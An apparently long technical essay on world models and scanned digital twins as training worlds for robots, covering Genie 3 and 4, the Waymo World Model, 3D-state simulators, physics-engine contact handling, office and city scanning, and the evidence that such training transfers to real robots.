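DeepMind connected Genie 3 to Street View on 19 May 2026. Users previously typed requests such as "take me to New York", according to heise online. They can now choose a place on a map, a visual style and a character. Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026) say in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* that both people and robots could use such worlds. Street View holds more than 280 billion images from 110 countries, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model*. At launch, however,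 the feature offered only places in the United States.

The Street View imagery sets the world's starting location, and Genie generates onwards from there. The robot's first view may show the right shopfront, but the alley round the corner may be invented, even if a Street View car once photographed it. A session lasts only 60 seconds, according to Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration*. In that time, the delivery robot, moving at 1.5 metres a second, would travel 90 metres, so it might not reach the corner.

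The early results were rough. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* found soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions in a former Google manager's examples. In a demonstration described by The Next Web, a character ran through a row of cacti without consequence. Jonathan Herbert of Google Maps was prouder of the spatial continuity, which lets a user turn through 360 degrees and find the same street as before. This is an advance on Oasis, but a full turn takes only seconds, so it tests only short-term memory.

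### Genie 4

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 28 October 2026 and opened it three weeks later to subscribers of Google's most expensive AI plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It adds sound, more natural human movement and better physics, including collisions and flowing water. The cactus demonstration is therefore an outdated guide to what Genie can do, though Google has not published measurements of how closely the new collisions match real ones.

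It isn't clear how long a Genie 4 world lasts. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. Google DeepMind's page on the model, *Genie 4*, puts continuous interaction at around a minute, less than the "few minutes" the laboratory gave for Genie 3. The figures may measure different things, such as how far back the memory reaches and how long the service lets a session run, but both are shorter than most grocery deliveries.

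The same page lists the model's limits. Details and objects can drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits or while the user moves around. Interactions among several independent agents remain a research problem, which limits the model's use for simulating scenes such as a crowded pavement. Genie 4 also cannot yet reproduce real locations "with perfect accuracy". No simulator can, but DeepMind gives no figure for the error, so readers cannot tell whether a kerb might be two centimetres out or two metres.

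DeepMind's robotics experiment with Genie 4 is at an early stage. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's language models, writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. DeepMind calls this "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". A caption like "pick up the cup" leaves out the finger positions and forces, which are the hard part for a policy. If the cup then rises in the simulation, it may do so only because of the caption.

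Gangwar describes a related feature in which a Gemini model monitors the scene and guides it so that a complex event plays out as intended. In a robot test, engineers would have to restrict this guidance to events outside the robot's control, such as the arrival of a bus. Otherwise, it could make up for the policy's mistakes.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo, which shares a parent company with DeepMind, presented a world model adapted from Genie 3 for testing its driving software. By then, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and its software had driven billions more in simulation.

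Genie 3 outputs only video, but Waymo's cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo therefore trained the model further to generate lidar readings along with the camera images, and the two have to agree. If the camera shows a lorry 20 metres ahead and the lidar puts it at 25, the driving software is handling a conflict it would rarely meet on the road, so engineers learn little from its response.

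Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can replay a recorded drive with different steering or speed, for example to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.
- **Scene layout.** They can change the road, set the traffic lights, and place other road users and decide how they behave.
- **Language.** They can type a change to the weather or time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

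Waymo argues that a learned model is better than a reconstruction for replaying drives with different actions. A reconstruction made with Gaussian splats visibly breaks down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, as Han and colleagues also found. The Waymo World Model fills the gaps with realistic detail.

But the realistic detail in a learned model's output can be wrong. Suppose a recorded car passed a parked van on the left, and an engineer asks what would have happened if it had passed on the right. The splats show a smear behind the van, which the engineer knows not to trust. The learned model might show a clear lane, or a woman with a pushchair, and the engineer cannot tell from the picture that the model made her up. An invented pedestrian is good enough for testing how the car treats pedestrians, but misleading for judging whether the real car could have passed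 safely that day. The other drivers' simulated reactions are just as uncertain, because the real drivers never had to respond to a pass on the right.

Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage, such as a drive through Norway or Death Valley, into a simulation of what its own cameras and lidar would have recorded there. It considers this the most realistic and factual use of the model because the scene comes from real footage. The model still has to infer the lidar readings. Waymo could check them by giving the model only the camera video from one of its own cars and comparing the generated lidar with the real readings, but its announcement reports no such comparison. The announcement also gives no figures for a more efficient version of the model that simulates longer scenes, such as a car squeezing through a narrow lane.

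### A tornado that nobody recorded

The announcement's most striking scenes show situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered: a tornado, an elephant on the road, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. The main appeal of a learned world model is that it can generate such scenes, but they are also the hardest of its output to check.

For ordinary traffic, engineers can test the model on recorded drives held back from training. They give it the opening seconds and the car's actual controls, then compare its output with what the sensors recorded. One mismatch proves little, since another driver could just as easily have changed lanes, but over thousands of drives the engineers can compare how often cars cut in or how closely pedestrians pass. Waymo has no comparable set of recordings for elephants. The generated animal may look right because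 Genie 3 trained on a huge variety of video, but video contains little information about how an elephant's skin reflects laser pulses or how the animal reacts to an electric car that stops four metres away.

Some parts of these scenes can be checked separately. A Waymo car could scan a real elephant at a zoo, which would show whether the simulated lidar returns are accurate but not whether the simulated behaviour is. A tornado is harder to check because it fills the air with dust and debris that scatter laser light, and it pushes the car sideways. Waymo describes camera and lidar output but does not mention simulated wind forces, so the scene may test whether the software recognises a tornado without testing whether the car can hold its lane in one.

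Waymo argues for using these scenes anyway because a simulator trained only on a company's own driving data has limited experience to draw on, and nobody can stage a tornado for a test. Parker-Holder and Fruchter make a similar argument for "what if" scenarios, from which agents can learn to handle unexpected situations. For many rare events, the only alternative to an unchecked simulation is no test at all. The simulated elephants may not need to be accurate either. The software needs to stop for a large, unfamiliar animal, and a wide range of slightly inaccurate elephants could exercise that ability quite well.

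This argument is convincing when the aim is to find faults. If the car drives into a generated elephant, engineers can examine the software's decisions and judge whether it would also hit a real one. A false alarm wastes an afternoon. The argument is much weaker as evidence of safety. A thousand independent runs without a collision would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for elephants as the model generates them. Waymo says that its scenes create "a more rigorous safety benchmark". This is true of the breadth of the test, but measurements would be needed to support the claim for the accuracy of each scene. Training on such scenes carries a further risk, because the policy can adapt to the model's mistakes.

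### Models that keep a 3D state

*Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (World Labs, 2026) classes Genie 3 as a renderer, a model that outputs pixels for human eyes and has no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. World Labs builds world models in competition with Google, but it also classes its own earlier model, RTFM, as a renderer.

DeepMind sees the absence of a 3D model as an advantage. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie 3's worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" than Gaussian splats because the model creates them frame by frame, and that their consistency emerged without any explicit 3D representation. *Advancing Open-source World Models* likewise reports long-term memory in a model developed from video generation. These results show that a network can keep a scene consistent for minutes without stored geometry, but an engineer still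 cannot look up measurements such as the height of a kerb.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), released for early access in September, falls between the two approaches. Each input photograph has a position in 3D space, and Atlas generates the view from the exact camera position the user specifies next. It can also export the scene as a point cloud or as Gaussian splats. Rubloff points out in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that RTFM could not do this.

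World Labs reports that its Atlas model invents less of a scene when it is given more photographs. In its example, Atlas produced an aerial view from one ground-level photograph of a garden. The garden was accurate and the rest was invented. A second photograph made the cottage next door accurate too, and a third did the same for the main house. Atlas can use more than a hundred photographs, which makes it attractive for copying a real street. But users still need to know which parts the photographs covered, because the invented house looked as convincing as the real garden. Atlas is also controlled by a camera path, whereas a robot's simulator has to respond to wheel speeds and pushes.

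Other systems simulate the world separately from drawing it. *PlayGen2* (2026) describes a game world generated by two networks. One updates a stored 3D map, the player's position, and a table with an entry for each object. The other turns that state into pictures. The first network never receives the pictures, so a smeared lamp post on the screen cannot corrupt the map. It can still drift, because it takes its own earlier predictions as input. It processes only the region around the player. Objects farther away stay in storage without moving, so a cyclist who rides out of range would stay frozen until the player came back.

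PlayGen2 learned from games, whose software records the position of every object, but no such record exists for a real street. *GenieDrive*, a driving model, applies a similar idea to roads by first predicting which parts of the surrounding space are occupied over time, then generating video from that prediction. *GenieDrive* argues that going straight from driving actions to video leads to physically inconsistent results. *Mundo* (2026) reconstructs an editable 3D scene from a few synchronised cameras, such as four phones, and lets users place ready-made robot models in it.

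### The 3D World Simulator

*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026), published in November by Columbia University and four partners, contains the most thorough test of a learned 3D state on robot tasks. Its model, the 3D World Simulator, starts from cameras that record depth as well as colour. Their readings form a cloud of points, each with a position, a colour and, where the robot's fingertips have touch sensors, a touch value.

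One network compresses the cloud into a coarse grid of small cubes (voxels), each holding a list of numbers. A second network takes the current grid, some earlier grids and the robot's action, and predicts the next grid. The first network then expands the predicted grid into points, each carrying a Gaussian splat, so the system can draw the scene from any angle, including from a camera on the robot's moving wrist. The system runs at 50 steps a second.

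To limit drift, the second network practises on its own predictions. Starting from a recorded grid zₜ, it predicts K steps ahead, each from the last, and training minimises

(1/K) Σ γᵏ⁻¹ |ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ|², summed over k = 1 to K

where ẑ is the predicted grid, z is the recorded one, and γ makes later steps count for less. K grows as training proceeds, so the network first learns to get single steps right. The researchers also add random noise to the earlier grids.

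Researchers recorded a two-armed robot for about two hours on each of six tasks, including folding cloth, threading rope and inserting a marker. They then ran their model and six others for 200 steps without correction and averaged the errors over those steps.

| Model | Type | Picture quality (PSNR, higher is better) | Average depth error | Error in 3D shape (lower is better) | Error in touch (lower is better) |
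|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D World Simulator | Learned 3D grid | 23.2 | 9.7% | 7.7 | 0.081 |
| Robot4DGen | Video | 20.6 | 17.2% | 10.4 | 0.128 |
| Interactive World Simulator | Video | 12.6 | 16.3% | 10.8 | 0.207 |
| Cosmos | Video | 18.5 | 14.7% | 12.4 | 0.135 |
| ParticleFormer | 3D particles | – | – | 13.8 | 0.151 |
| PointWorld | 3D particles | – | – | 15.3 | 0.148 |
| PGND | 3D particles | – | – | 17.1 | 0.208 |

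The 3D World Simulator came first on every measure. Surprisingly, the three older particle models, which also represent the world in 3D, made larger shape errors than all three video models. The particle models deteriorated over long runs, particularly where one object hid another. A 3D state alone therefore doesn't prevent drift, and much of the new model's advantage must come from how it represents and learns that state.

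Although the simulator scored best, its errors could still cause problems. An average depth error of 9.7 per cent is nearly five centimetres at half a metre from the camera, although much of it may come from the edges of objects. If the steps are a fiftieth of a second apart, 200 of them cover only four seconds. Even so, policies trained on the simulator's generated demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on real ones. Neither DeepMind nor Waymo has published evidence this strong for using their models with robots.

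The model covers only a fixed workspace around the robot. The researchers can add a static background of Gaussian splats, such as a street, but nothing in it reacts to the robot or to other objects. They leave multi-room scenes and mobile robots to future work. On a separate collection of 198 everyday objects, the model predicted the shapes of unfamiliar objects better than competing methods but rendered them less well, because those methods started from splats already fitted to each object.

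### Geometry, memory and contact

A frame-by-frame model such as Genie does not guarantee consistent or accurate geometry. Two views of the same doorway may imply different widths, so a robot that fits through in one may scrape the frame in the other. A model that draws every view from one 3D state avoids this contradiction, but the doorway can still be ten centimetres too narrow in every view, and only a comparison with the real doorway can reveal the error. With enough photographs, Atlas falls somewhere between these two kinds of model, and a surveyor can at least measure its exported splats.

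Memory is easier to achieve. A stored map keeps the parked van in place for as long as the program runs, whereas Genie's memory fades after a minute or two. The simulation can still be wrong about the van if the network that updates the map moves it, or if the real driver would have left by then.

Contact is the weakest point of all these systems. A conventional physics engine has a rule that pushes solid objects apart when they touch. It may have the wrong friction or mass, but it won't normally let a robot drive through a wall. In Genie and the Waymo World Model, a wall stops the robot only if the network predicts that it will. The 3D World Simulator comes closest to representing contact, since it predicts what the fingertips would feel, but it learned to do this from recordings and has no rule that stops a finger from sinking into a box. A splat file exported from Atlas has no such rule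 either, so a robot would pass through it until someone added surfaces that a physics engine can use.

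## Making a scanned place solid enough for a robot to train in

A robot placed on a street made of Gaussian splats falls through the pavement. In its guide to loading phone scans into Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, NVIDIA therefore tells users to add a flat ground plane and align it with the visible floor by hand. Ordinary 3D shapes have the same problem. In a beginners' exercise in NVIDIA's *Physics Simulation Fundamentals*, a cube drops through the ground until the user marks it as something that can collide.

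A flat ground plane is enough to simulate a bare office floor, but kerbs and walls need a collision mesh, an invisible surface of triangles that the physics engine uses to work out what the robot touches. Engineers also have to give movable objects a mass and a friction value, and add joints to objects with hinges or wheels.

The scene also has to be the right size. Photographs alone can't determine its size, because a street and a perfect half-size model of it produce the same pictures. If a copy is 5 per cent too large, a 60-centimetre gap between two bollards becomes 63 centimetres, and a robot 61 centimetres wide will learn to drive through a gap that is too narrow for it in the real street.

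### How a physics engine computes contact

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the physics engine from the simulation platform, which adds scenes, cameras and robot models. Isaac Sim is a platform that can run NVIDIA's own engine, PhysX, or Newton, an open-source engine started by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. MuJoCo, from Google DeepMind, is another engine, and Newton includes a version of it that runs on graphics processors.

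At each step, the engine first finds which shapes are touching. A scene with 1,000 shapes has almost half a million pairs, so Newton draws a box around each shape and discards the pairs whose boxes don't overlap. For each remaining pair, it records where the shapes touch, the direction in which they should push apart, and the distance between them, which is negative if they overlap. According to Newton's *Collisions*, the next stage uses only these records, not the mesh's triangles. If a wall is misplaced in the mesh, the engine will therefore apply force in the wrong place.

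The engine then computes the forces. The equation of motion in MuJoCo's *Computation* is

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

where v̇ is the acceleration of the robot's joints, M is its inertia, c collects gravity and the effects of rotation, and τ is the force from motors and springs. The contact forces are f, and Jᵀ converts them into forces at the joints. The hard part is finding f, which has to obey two rules at every ordinary contact. Surfaces can push but not pull, so the force pressing them together, fₙ, is never negative. Friction can't exceed μfₙ, where μ is the friction coefficient. A 40-kilogram delivery robot presses on level paving with about 390 newtons, so on wet leaves with μ = 0.2, friction can supply at most 78 newtons to stop it.

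Many engines treat surfaces as perfectly hard, so two objects push on each other only when they touch. With friction, calculating the forces exactly can take impractically long in the worst case. MuJoCo instead lets surfaces sink into each other slightly, which turns the calculation into an optimisation problem with a single best answer that a computer can find quickly. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes the same trade-off in another engine, which allows small violations of its constraints in order to stay stable at large time steps.

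Soft contact can let objects slip, so a cup in a simulated grip can creep downwards when a real one would stay put. MuJoCo has an optional correction for this, but it can make complicated contacts unstable. MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact on the grounds that all real materials deform, and that the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft by design. This is a good defence, but the simulated softness still has to match that of the real material.

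Engines also simplify shapes. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces each mesh with its convex hull, the shape cling film would make if stretched tightly around the object. A wheelie bin's hull is close to its true shape, but the hull of a scanned office is a solid block that fills the room, so the user has to cut the scan into many convex pieces first. Isaac Sim also uses hulls by default, which can cause similar trouble with furniture. In a demonstration in NVIDIA's *Rigid-Body Simulation*, cubes hit a bar stool without following the true shape of its legs.

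Newton can keep an object's hollows and holes by storing a grid of distances to the nearest surface. Its documentation suggests a coarse grid, such as 64 cells along the longest side, when precision isn't important. Each cell would be 0.8 millimetres wide on a 5-centimetre connector, but 31 centimetres wide on a 20-metre stretch of street. That is about twice the height of a kerb, so engineers would need to use a finer grid or split the street into smaller pieces.

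These engines also usually model contact at points, whereas a rubber fingertip touches a cup over a patch. Newton offers a more detailed model that spreads pressure across the patch, and NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* recommends it for tasks such as plugging in connectors.

These choices can change results substantially. In one manipulation experiment that Wong and colleagues cite, the error in simulated positions was almost three times as large with one contact engine as with another on the same platform. The more accurate engine was an older one that is also called Newton. Isaac Lab, the training software that works with Isaac Sim, lets developers swap the engine while keeping the task the same, so they can easily check whether a policy depends on one engine's approximations.

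### Passing through a thin plate

A physics engine computes positions only at separate moments, so a moving object can pass through a thin surface without the engine detecting an overlap, an error engineers call tunnelling. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, an object moving at 2 metres a second advances 1 centimetre per step, and can therefore be in front of a 5-millimetre plate at one step and behind it at the next.

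A simple engine is less likely to miss a collision with a longer object, because an object d millimetres long overlaps the plate during 5 + d millimetres of travel. A 3-millimetre piece of gravel overlaps it for 8 millimetres, so at 10 millimetres per step the engine would miss the collision about one time in five. An object longer than 5 millimetres will always overlap the plate at some step, but it may be most of the way through by then, and the engine may push it out on the far side.

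Five milliseconds is a realistic time step. NVIDIA's example of a robot arm picking up a cube in Newton splits each 1/120 of a second into two steps of about 4.2 milliseconds. A shorter step reduces tunnelling, but halving it doubles the number of steps to compute.

Engines have other safeguards. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, PhysX by default starts generating contacts when two shapes come within 4 centimetres, and the force builds up smoothly as they get closer. With 5-millisecond steps, an object would have to travel faster than 8 metres a second to cross that zone in one step. Engineers can also turn on continuous collision detection. In the version Unity describes for its game engine, the program sweeps the object along its path, finds the moment of impact and moves the object only that far. This takes more computing time.

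Scanned walls need particular care because the camera usually captures only one side of them, so the mesh is a sheet with no thickness. A delivery robot's body is too large to pass through the sheet in one simulation step, but a fingertip or a dropped key might. Engineers can reduce the risk by thickening the sheet on the side where no robot goes.

### From a walk through an office to a training world

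In July 2026, Niantic Spatial and Flexion, which makes software for humanoid robots, published a detailed account of the whole process (Niantic Spatial, 2026). The two companies scanned their own offices, in London and Zurich, and trained policies in the copies.

An operator walks through the place once with a 360-degree camera and needs no laser scanner. According to Niantic Spatial's *Addressing the Robotics Sim-to-Real Gap with USDZ Export in Scaniverse* (2026), a camera costing as little as $500 can capture an entire street or large indoor space in five minutes. Software then calculates where the camera was for each picture and fits Gaussian splats to the pictures.

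The software derives the collision mesh from the same reconstruction. Blank white walls are hard to reconstruct because matching points between photographs requires visible detail. Without it, the mesh comes out lumpy or full of holes. Niantic Spatial therefore uses a neural network called MVSAnywhere, which estimates depth from several views and produces flatter surfaces.

The splats and the mesh go into one file, at the correct scale and with gravity pointing the right way, so they don't have to be aligned by hand as NVIDIA's phone-scan guide required. Isaac Sim renders the robot's camera view from the splats and uses the invisible mesh for the surfaces the robot stands on and bumps into.

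Flexion then trains a navigation policy by reinforcement learning. The policy takes in a colour image, readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors, and the position of a nearby goal relative to the robot. It outputs a velocity, and a separate walking policy, trained beforehand, moves the legs. Training rewards the navigation policy for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles, and penalises it for collisions and falls. Many simulated robots practise in the same office at once on a single graphics processor, and the companies report that training takes hours.

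The navigation policy has to keep the robot away from desks, so an error of a centimetre in the mesh will rarely matter. Simulated training is now moving on to jobs such as aligning gears and connecting cables (Docca, *Practice Makes Precise*, 2026), where an error of a millimetre could ruin an attempt. World Labs says in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that it is also developing a real-to-sim-to-real engine.

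### When the visible wall and the solid wall disagree

Suppose the collision wall lies 4 centimetres behind the visible one. A simulated robot can then push its shoulder 4 centimetres into the visible wall without losing any reward. Shorter paths reach the goal sooner, so training favours cutting corners, and the policy may learn to pass 2 centimetres from the collision wall, which is 2 centimetres inside the visible one. A real robot following the same policy would hit the wall.

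If the collision wall stands 4 centimetres in front of the visible one, the robot loses reward for touching empty space and learns to keep a wider distance. The extra distance does little harm in a corridor, but the same error on both sides of a 70-centimetre doorway narrows it to 62 centimetres. A robot 64 centimetres wide would fit through the real doorway with 3 centimetres to spare on each side, but it can't get through the simulated one, so it learns to avoid the doorway.

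If the error is the same everywhere, the policy learns one wrong margin for every wall, which engineers may notice and correct. An error that varies from wall to wall is harder to find, because the policy could learn that the wall with the blue poster gives way but the one by the kitchen doesn't, and it would then graze only some of the real walls.

Niantic Spatial derives both layers from one reconstruction. The best argument for this is that errors do less damage when both layers share them. If the splats and the mesh both put a wall 4 centimetres too far back, the simulated room is slightly the wrong size, but the robot still collides with the surface it sees. A policy that learned how far to stay from visible walls would still be roughly right in the real room.

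Niantic Spatial describes the splat and mesh layers as aligned "by construction", which is too strong. A splat scene has no exact surface, but the mesh needs one, and simplifying the mesh for collisions can shift its surface again. The company gives no measurement of the remaining mismatch. Engineers could measure it by placing a virtual camera in the scene and comparing the distance to the splats with the distance to the mesh at each pixel.

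Thin objects are an obvious place to look for holes in the collision mesh. Niantic Spatial's *Industrial-Scale Digital Twins From a 25-Acre Drone Pass* promotes splats as better than meshes for girders and chain-link fences. But in a robot's training world, a fence can look perfect while its collision mesh has a hole big enough to walk through.

### Four policies in two offices

Niantic Spatial and Flexion compared four navigation policies in simulated copies of the two offices. Each policy made 1,024 attempts, called rollouts, from the same starting positions to the same targets. The companies recorded successes, falls and attempts that timed out after 120 seconds.

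| Sensor | Where the policy trained | Success in Flexion's office | Success in Niantic Spatial's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Generated shapes without textures | 93.8% | 70.9% |
| Colour camera | The same generated shapes | Below the depth policy | Below the depth policy |
| Colour camera | Synthetic office with textures | Below the depth policy | Below the depth policy |
| Colour camera | Splat reconstruction of the real office | 97.8% | 75.0% |

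Only the camera policy trained in the reconstruction beat the depth policy. The other two camera policies fell further behind in Niantic Spatial's office, which was the harder environment.

The camera policy led the depth policy by about four percentage points in both offices, but the relative reduction in failures was much larger in Flexion's. There, the camera policy failed about 23 times against the depth policy's 63, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. In Niantic Spatial's office, it failed 256 times against about 298, a reduction of only 14 per cent. If the rollouts there are treated as independent, the 95 per cent range for the lead is roughly 0.3 to 7.9 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but only narrowly. The range also doesn't account for differences between training runs, which can produce policies of different quality even with identical settings. The companies report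 only one score per policy in each office.

A larger problem is that the winning policy had trained in a reconstruction of the office where it was tested, while the depth policy had trained among generated shapes. Because the policies differed in both sensor and training place, the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from colour pictures and how much from training in a copy of the building. Training a depth policy in the reconstruction would have helped to separate the two effects, as would testing the London policy in Zurich.

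The test also used the kind of world the winning policy had trained in. If the splats blur a table edge, the policy has seen that blur many times, and any mesh error it learned to use in training will still work in the test. A new scan of the same office, made on another day with the chairs moved, would have been a harder test.

The companies also ran the policy on a physical humanoid, with no further training on real data. The robot walked to three targets in a real office and coped with rearranged furniture. The companies describe the policy as "on par" with a depth policy in normal navigation, but they give no success rate or number of attempts. The transfer works at least some of the time, which is more than the sources for the copied cities reported, but it is unknown how often the robot would collide with things over longer use.

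The most interesting real-world cases involve obstacles that the depth camera handled badly: a blue mat with a raised edge, a thin tripod and a sheet of glass. None of these was in the scan in that form, yet the companies report that the camera policy dealt with them. They attribute this to the simulated robots' repeated collisions with related objects, such as windows, which taught them to treat framed, glassy surfaces as obstacles. This is plausible but needs testing, for instance by retraining the policy in a copy with the windows removed. The policy also used an image network already trained on a large scale, which may account for some of its ability to recognise glass. The companies acknowledge that the policy copes less well with objects very unlike those it trained on.

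All of this evidence comes from the two companies selling the method. They also say it cuts the time needed to adapt a robot to a new site from months to days, but they don't report a deployment that took days.

### What a scan leaves out

A scan captures a single moment, so nothing in it moves. Engineers have to add simulated people and other robots afterwards. Making scanned furniture movable is more work, because the scan joins a chair to the floor. An engineer has to cut the chair out of both the splats and the mesh, fill the hole it leaves, and give it a mass. A door also needs a hinge. Niantic Spatial plans to generate variants of a scanned scene with doors open or closed and furniture in different places.

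The lighting is also fixed in the scan, so an office scanned on a sunny morning keeps its bright patches on the carpet even in a simulated evening. The company introduced a relighting tool for splats in September 2026. Another option is to scan the place several times in different light. Objects added to the scene also need shadows, since a robot that casts none may look wrong in its own camera images. NVIDIA's guide uses a simple stand-in surface to catch these shadows.

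Surfaces that the camera didn't capture are missing or unreliable in the scan. The easiest fix is to go back and film the missed areas, such as the space behind a desk. A generative model such as Atlas, from World Labs, can fill the remaining gaps, but the robot can then collide with surfaces the model guessed, such as the back of a cupboard. Engineers could mark these invented surfaces and leave them out of safety tests.

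Engineers can't read material properties off a picture, so they have to look up typical values for each kind of object or measure them. They can measure friction by tilting a board until a block on it starts to slide. The friction coefficient is the tangent of that angle, so a block that slides at about 39 degrees has a coefficient of 0.8, and one that slides at about 11 degrees has a coefficient of 0.2. The simulation company Lightwheel uses real measurements to tune ready-made objects for Newton, and the next stage of preparing a policy includes estimating friction and motor behaviour from the robot's own movements. Cables and cloth bend, so they need a different kind of model, which Newton can run alongside the rigid robot.

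### From an office to a city

Taking the pictures is no longer the main obstacle to doing this for a city. Spexi, Niantic Spatial's partner for drone images, has more than 10,000 pilots, and a flight over 25 acres takes about seven minutes, according to Radiance Fields' *Niantic Spatial and Spexi Announce Partnership for City Scale Gaussian Splats*. At that rate, photographing the world's 800,000 square kilometres of built-up land would take about 7.9 million flights, or roughly 92 hours of flying per pilot. Travel, weather and permits would multiply that figure, but the scale of the work is not unreasonable.

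Drone pictures are much less suitable for simulating physical contact. Each pixel in Spexi's images covers 2.8 centimetres of ground, so an error of one or two pixels is as large as the wall mismatch that misled the robot. Someone would also have to film the pavements from ground level. In a city with 5,000 kilometres of streets and a pavement on each side, this would take about 2,000 hours at a steady 5 kilometres an hour.

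The physics software would have to change as well. Many programs that run on graphics processors store positions as 32-bit numbers, which lose precision as they grow. At 100 kilometres from the origin, the closest positions these numbers can distinguish are about 8 millimetres apart. If the origin is the centre of the Earth, the gap at the surface is half a metre. A planet-sized simulator would therefore have to divide the world into tiles and measure positions from a local origin in each.

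Cesium's *Introducing 3D Gaussian Splats with Hierarchical Level of Detail Using 3D Tiles* (2026) describes software that already streams city-sized splat scenes with coarser tiles in the distance, much as Amap's does. Collision surfaces are harder to handle this way. With a thousand robots spread over a city, the simulator needs fine detail under every one of them. If it swaps a coarse tile for a fine one under a robot, the ground may rise by several centimetres, and the physics engine may respond to the sudden overlap by throwing the robot into the air.

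Newton's version of MuJoCo can't currently run different worlds in parallel, so a thousand robots training at once would all practise in copies of the same street. To train them in different streets, developers would have to put all the streets into one large shared world or use another solver.

The Rancho Cordova model avoids most of these problems because it is meant to help planners test traffic patterns, as Rossi explains in *City Adds Digital Twin to Growing AI and Robotics Initiative* (2026). A traffic simulation needs lanes and street widths, but it doesn't need to reproduce the bump of a wheel hitting a kerb.

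Upkeep may be the largest cost. A city has hundreds of thousands of bins, gates and parked bicycles, and many of them will have moved by the day after the scan. Niantic Spatial plans to add automatic labels, which would help software choose typical masses and friction values but would not show that a particular gate sticks. The company says that continuously updated models of specific places are still largely lacking.

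A delivery firm could train its robots without a detailed copy of a whole city. It could make accurate collision surfaces for the pavements, ramps and crossings on its routes, use plain boxes for the buildings behind them, and rescan a stretch whenever its robots start getting stuck there.

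## Choosing the training worlds and teaching the robot in them

For the same money, a robotics team can copy a few streets accurately or many streets roughly. Depending on that choice, an Earth-sized simulator could train a robot on an accurate copy of the street where it will work, or on rough copies of thousands of different streets so that it learns to cope with one it has never seen.

### Streets rebuilt from city-tour videos

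*UrbanVerse* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses many approximate copies of real streets, built from 32 YouTube city-tour videos filmed in 27 cities across 24 countries. Its software estimates depth and the camera's path, finds the objects, and works out each one's position and orientation. It then replaces each object with a similar one from a library of 102,444 ready-made 3D models, so a red hatchback in Cape Town becomes a different red hatchback. GPT-4.1, a language model that can also interpret images, estimated properties such as each 3D model's size and mass from pictures. The team made 160 scenes by choosing five sets of replacements for each video.

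These scenes are too inaccurate to be digital twins. When the team tested the software on 45 recorded drives for which they knew the objects' true positions, it misplaced objects by an average of 1.4 metres and got their orientation wrong by about 20 degrees. The software also sets every pavement 15 centimetres above the road, so a robot can't learn about higher or lower kerbs.

The team trained a navigation policy in these scenes by reinforcement learning, then tested it in ten simulated streets built by artists who had no access to the training scenes. Success rose as the number of street layouts grew from 1 to 32, and rose again with more variants of each layout. A policy trained on 160 of the video-based scenes succeeded 41.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent for one trained on 160 scenes from UrbanSim, an earlier simulator that arranges objects from six templates. This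 suggests that extra worlds help only if they differ from one another in the ways real streets do.

Liu and colleagues report that the failure rate E follows a power law,

E = βN^(−α)

where N is the number of layouts and β and α are constants fitted to the results. The value of α matters a great deal to anyone planning to copy the Earth. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many layouts, which is about ten times as many if α is 0.3 and about a thousand times as many if α is 0.1. The team fitted the law for layouts to only four points, and success rose slowly at first and then sharply, which a power law doesn't predict. It is therefore a weak guide to what the thousandth layout would add.

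The most useful comparison for an Earth-sized simulator was a check in which the team trained policies in a perfect copy of each test street, then changed the routes. These policies succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.9 per cent for the policy that had never seen the street. Training in one perfect copy worked better than training in 160 template streets but worse than training in 160 varied ones.

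These scenes, unlike the copied cities described earlier, have produced a policy that ran on physical robots. With no real-world training, a wheeled delivery robot made by Coco Robotics used it to attempt 16 routes on real streets three times each, and succeeded in 77.1 per cent of the attempts. The best competing policy succeeded in 47.9 per cent, and the one trained on template streets in 18.8 per cent. On a four-legged robot, the policy trained in these scenes had a success rate of 89.7 per cent.

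But the routes averaged only 24.6 metres. A 500-metre delivery contains about 20 such stretches, and if the robot had an independent 77 per cent chance of completing each one, it would finish without help about once in 180 trips. The team's one long test fits this rough estimate. At the same rate, the robot would fail about three times on the 337-metre route, and a human operator had to intervene twice.

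*SimWorld-Robotics* (Zhuang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) generates entire cities from rules. It lays out a road network, lines it with buildings, adds benches and trees, and finally adds traffic and pedestrians. The cities average two square kilometres, and it can generate any number of them. The poor results of the template streets are a reason for caution, although a different generator made those streets. The benchmark results for SimWorld-Robotics come from simulated robots, so they can't show whether training in these cities transfers to the real world.

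### When an accurate copy is worth more

A robot that will work in only one place needs less variety in its training worlds. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes RialTo, which scans a real scene into a digital twin with moving parts, such as hinges. RialTo trains a policy in the twin by reinforcement learning, starting from real demonstrations, and then transfers it to the physical robot. Across eight manipulation tasks, the success rate under disturbances was more than 67 percentage points higher than with imitation alone.

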